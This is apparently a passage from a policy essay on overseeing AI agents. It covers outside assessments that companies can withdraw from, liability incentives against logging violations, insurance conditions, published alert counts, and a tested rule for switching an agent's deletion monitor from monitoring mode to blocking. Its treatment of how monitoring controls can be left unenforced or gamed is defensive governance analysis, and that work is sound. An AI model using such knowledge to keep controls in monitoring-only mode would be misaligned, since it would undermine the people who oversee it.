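A fixed computing threshold like that one covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost $5 million in less than seven years. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, which only postpones the problem, but its revenue test exempts small companies from the most demanding duties however cheap computing becomes.

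Amodei also wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to lock in a weak rule would normally want federal law to block stricter state rules. But large companies can comply with fifty sets of state rules more easily than small ones can, so his position is only modest evidence of good faith. His motives matter less than who would have to obey the final law and whether anyone would enforce it against Anthropic.

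### Outside assessment by permission

Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because one company that defects can put the public at risk. Voluntary outside assessment has a similar weakness. Between February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

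The public therefore can't tell from the report whether any company besides these four took part and then left after seeing a bad private assessment. Similarly, some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it, so the public didn't see the results.

The companies could also remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

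METR did win an important change, because some companies had the right to approve the final report under earlier arrangements and none did this time. It may also have had to accept the terms to get any access at all. But an assessor who needs an invitation to come back has a reason to be tactful. In the pollution experiment in Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them. A law could have a similar effect by giving assessors a right of access and requiring a company to announce when it withdraws.

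### Liability can discourage logging

Negligence law already gives companies one reason to act on a known danger. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. This is close to the break-even rule. A plaintiff can use a log of earlier violations to prove that the company knew the probability was high.

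The trouble is that a company can also avoid having such a log. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI's defense is partly that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Suppose an agent might cause a $10 million accident for a customer, and the company has three choices:

| What the company does | Chance of the accident each year | Chance that a court holds the company liable | Expected liability per year |
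|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't log | 5% | 20% | $100,000 |
| Logs violations but does nothing | 5% | 80% | $400,000 |
| Logs violations and fixes them | 1% | 20% | $20,000 |

Logging violations without fixing them is the worst choice for the company, as it should be under the law. But if logging is optional, the company will fix violations only when that costs less than $80,000 a year. Otherwise it saves money by not logging. If the law requires logging, the company will spend up to $380,000 on fixes, which is close to the $400,000 a year of harm that the fixes prevent.

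These figures are invented, but they show why a record-keeping duty like Article 12's can be valuable even though a monitoring-only control satisfies it. The duty stops a company from choosing to stay ignorant, and liability can then give it a reason to act on what it logs. The amounts are also realistic only if a court can identify the harm and the company can pay for it, which may not be true of a catastrophe.

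American company law partly addresses deliberate ignorance. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring central risks, or who set one up and consciously ignore its warnings. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety and had treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. But such cases are hard to win, and any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the people who were hurt.

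The law can also protect companies that act late. A team might fear that switching a control to blocking after an accident would be an admission that it should have been blocking before. US federal courts generally don't allow evidence of a later fix to prove earlier negligence, although lawyers can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the fix was feasible. Aviation goes further by rewarding pilots who disclose violations. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties only for violations that a company reports and fixes within a set time.

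### Insurance conditions and published counts

An insurer can ask for a working control before anything goes wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber-insurance policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity, besides a password, for access to its systems. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the second proof was required only for the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy, which left it without cover.

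An insurer could similarly refuse to pay for files that an agent deletes if the deletion control is still in monitoring mode after an agreed date. The insurer would have to test the setting rather than ask the customer, who might see AWS's "ACTIVE" label and honestly believe that the control blocks deletions. It should also state the condition clearly, or the customer may learn what it means only after a loss.

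Insurance is a weak way to prevent the largest harms. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses no more than that if an accident costs $5 billion. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base premiums on. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, and an insurer that excludes AI entirely has no reason to inspect anyone's controls.

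Companies could instead publish how many severe alerts remain unresolved. The number would help customers and insurers only if it came with the flows behind it:

alerts open at the end = alerts open at the start + new alerts − alerts closed

A company should publish its reasons for closing alerts and the age of the oldest open alert, and let an outsider recheck a random sample of those it dismissed. The number of open alerts can fall even if the company fixes few problems. Suppose it begins a quarter with 40 open alerts, receives 100 and closes 120, leaving 20. Engineers may have fixed 110 problems and dismissed only ten false alarms, but the total would be the same if they had dismissed 110 alerts and fixed ten problems.

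Publication could also make a company look worse for having a good monitor. A more thorough monitor will find more violations, while a competitor can halve its alerts by raising a threshold, so comparing companies by raw totals would be misleading. The share of severe alerts still open after 30 days is a fairer measure, although a company can improve that figure too by rating fewer alerts as severe.

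### A written rule for switching

A company doesn't need a new law to set a date for its own decision. Suppose the agents at the imaginary company from the first section attempt 50,000 deletions a day, including the 100 harmful ones. Before starting its detector in monitoring mode, the company could adopt this rule:

| Part of the rule | What it states |
|---|---|
| Scope | Deletions by agents, and no other actions |
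| Owner | The head of operations, by name, with a named deputy |
| Expiry | Monitoring mode ends after 60 days |
| Test for wrong blocks | No false positives among 3,000 reviewed legitimate deletions |
| Test for missed harm | The control catches at least 270 of 300 planted harmful deletions |
| If it passes both | Blocking starts within two working days |
| If it fails either | The team has 30 days to fix the control and repeat both tests once, with new samples |
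| If nobody decides by a deadline | Agents lose permission to delete until the owner decides |

The owner should answer both for lost files and for delayed work, so that fear of one kind of blame doesn't settle the decision.

The number 3,000 comes from a short calculation. If the control wrongly flags a share *p* of legitimate deletions, the chance that it flags none of *n* is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the chance that reviewers find no false positives in a sample of 3,000 is just under 5%. So if they find none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.1%. For any sample with no false positives, that limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the sample size.

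At that limit, the control would wrongly block about 50 of the company's legitimate deletions a day. It caught 270 of 300 harmful deletions, which puts the lower limit for its detection rate at about 87%, or 87 correct blocks a day. Blocking would then prevent more damage than it caused if an average harmful deletion did more than about 0.6 times as much damage as a wrong block. The control's narrow scope keeps this threshold low. If the same error rate applied to all one million daily actions, there would be about 1,000 wrong blocks a day, and an average harmful deletion would have to do more than about 11.5 times as much damage as a wrong block.

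The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company draws the 3,000 deletions at random from all its teams and types of work, including rare jobs such as closing the accounts at the end of the year.
- The deletions are independent. If they come in batches of 30 nearly identical ones, the sample is worth closer to 100, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.
- Reviewers can tell which deletions are legitimate. They should decide before they see the control's verdict, so that it can't influence them.
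- The company fixes the sample size in advance and doesn't change the control during the test.
- Future work resembles the work in the sample.

The planted deletions also have to resemble real accidents, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. But without that test, a control that never flagged anything would pass.

Reviewing the 3,000 deletions at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour would take 250 hours, or about 16 working days for two people, which is well within 60 days. A company with less work to sample could run a smaller test, but if it found no false positives in 300 legitimate deletions, it could only put the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 1%.

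A good control can easily fail the test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of producing at least one false positive among 3,000 deletions. A company that considers this too strict can test a sample of about 4,750 and allow one false positive, which gives the same upper limit, but it has to choose before seeing the results. It also shouldn't keep retesting an unchanged control, because one with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

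After a second failure, the control's owner should have three options. The first is to block only a type of deletion that passes its own test, such as deleting a shared folder. The second is to let the agent continue but move flagged files to a recoverable folder for a week, so that a wrong decision does much less harm. The third is to keep the control in monitoring mode and record why, who could be hurt and when the decision expires. The third option is a waiver, so the company's board should see how many times the owner has renewed it.

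The most contentious part of the rule is that the agents' permission to delete is suspended if nobody decides. This is a slower form of OpenAI's default to pause. It inconveniences the teams that rely on the agents, which gives them a reason to help finish the review. The company could instead have the control start blocking automatically, as Microsoft's optional setting does, but it might then enforce a control that nobody had tested. When delaying a deletion could be dangerous, such as when leaked passwords have to be removed from a public website, the rule should let a person do it by hand.

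The rule also needs to let the owner return the control to monitoring, for up to 14 days, if staff confirm more than 350 wrong blocks in a week (about 0.1% of legitimate deletions). The company should run a new test whenever the detector or the agents' underlying model is updated, since the old sample is weak evidence of how the new version will behave. It can keep the old version blocking while it tests the new one in shadow mode.
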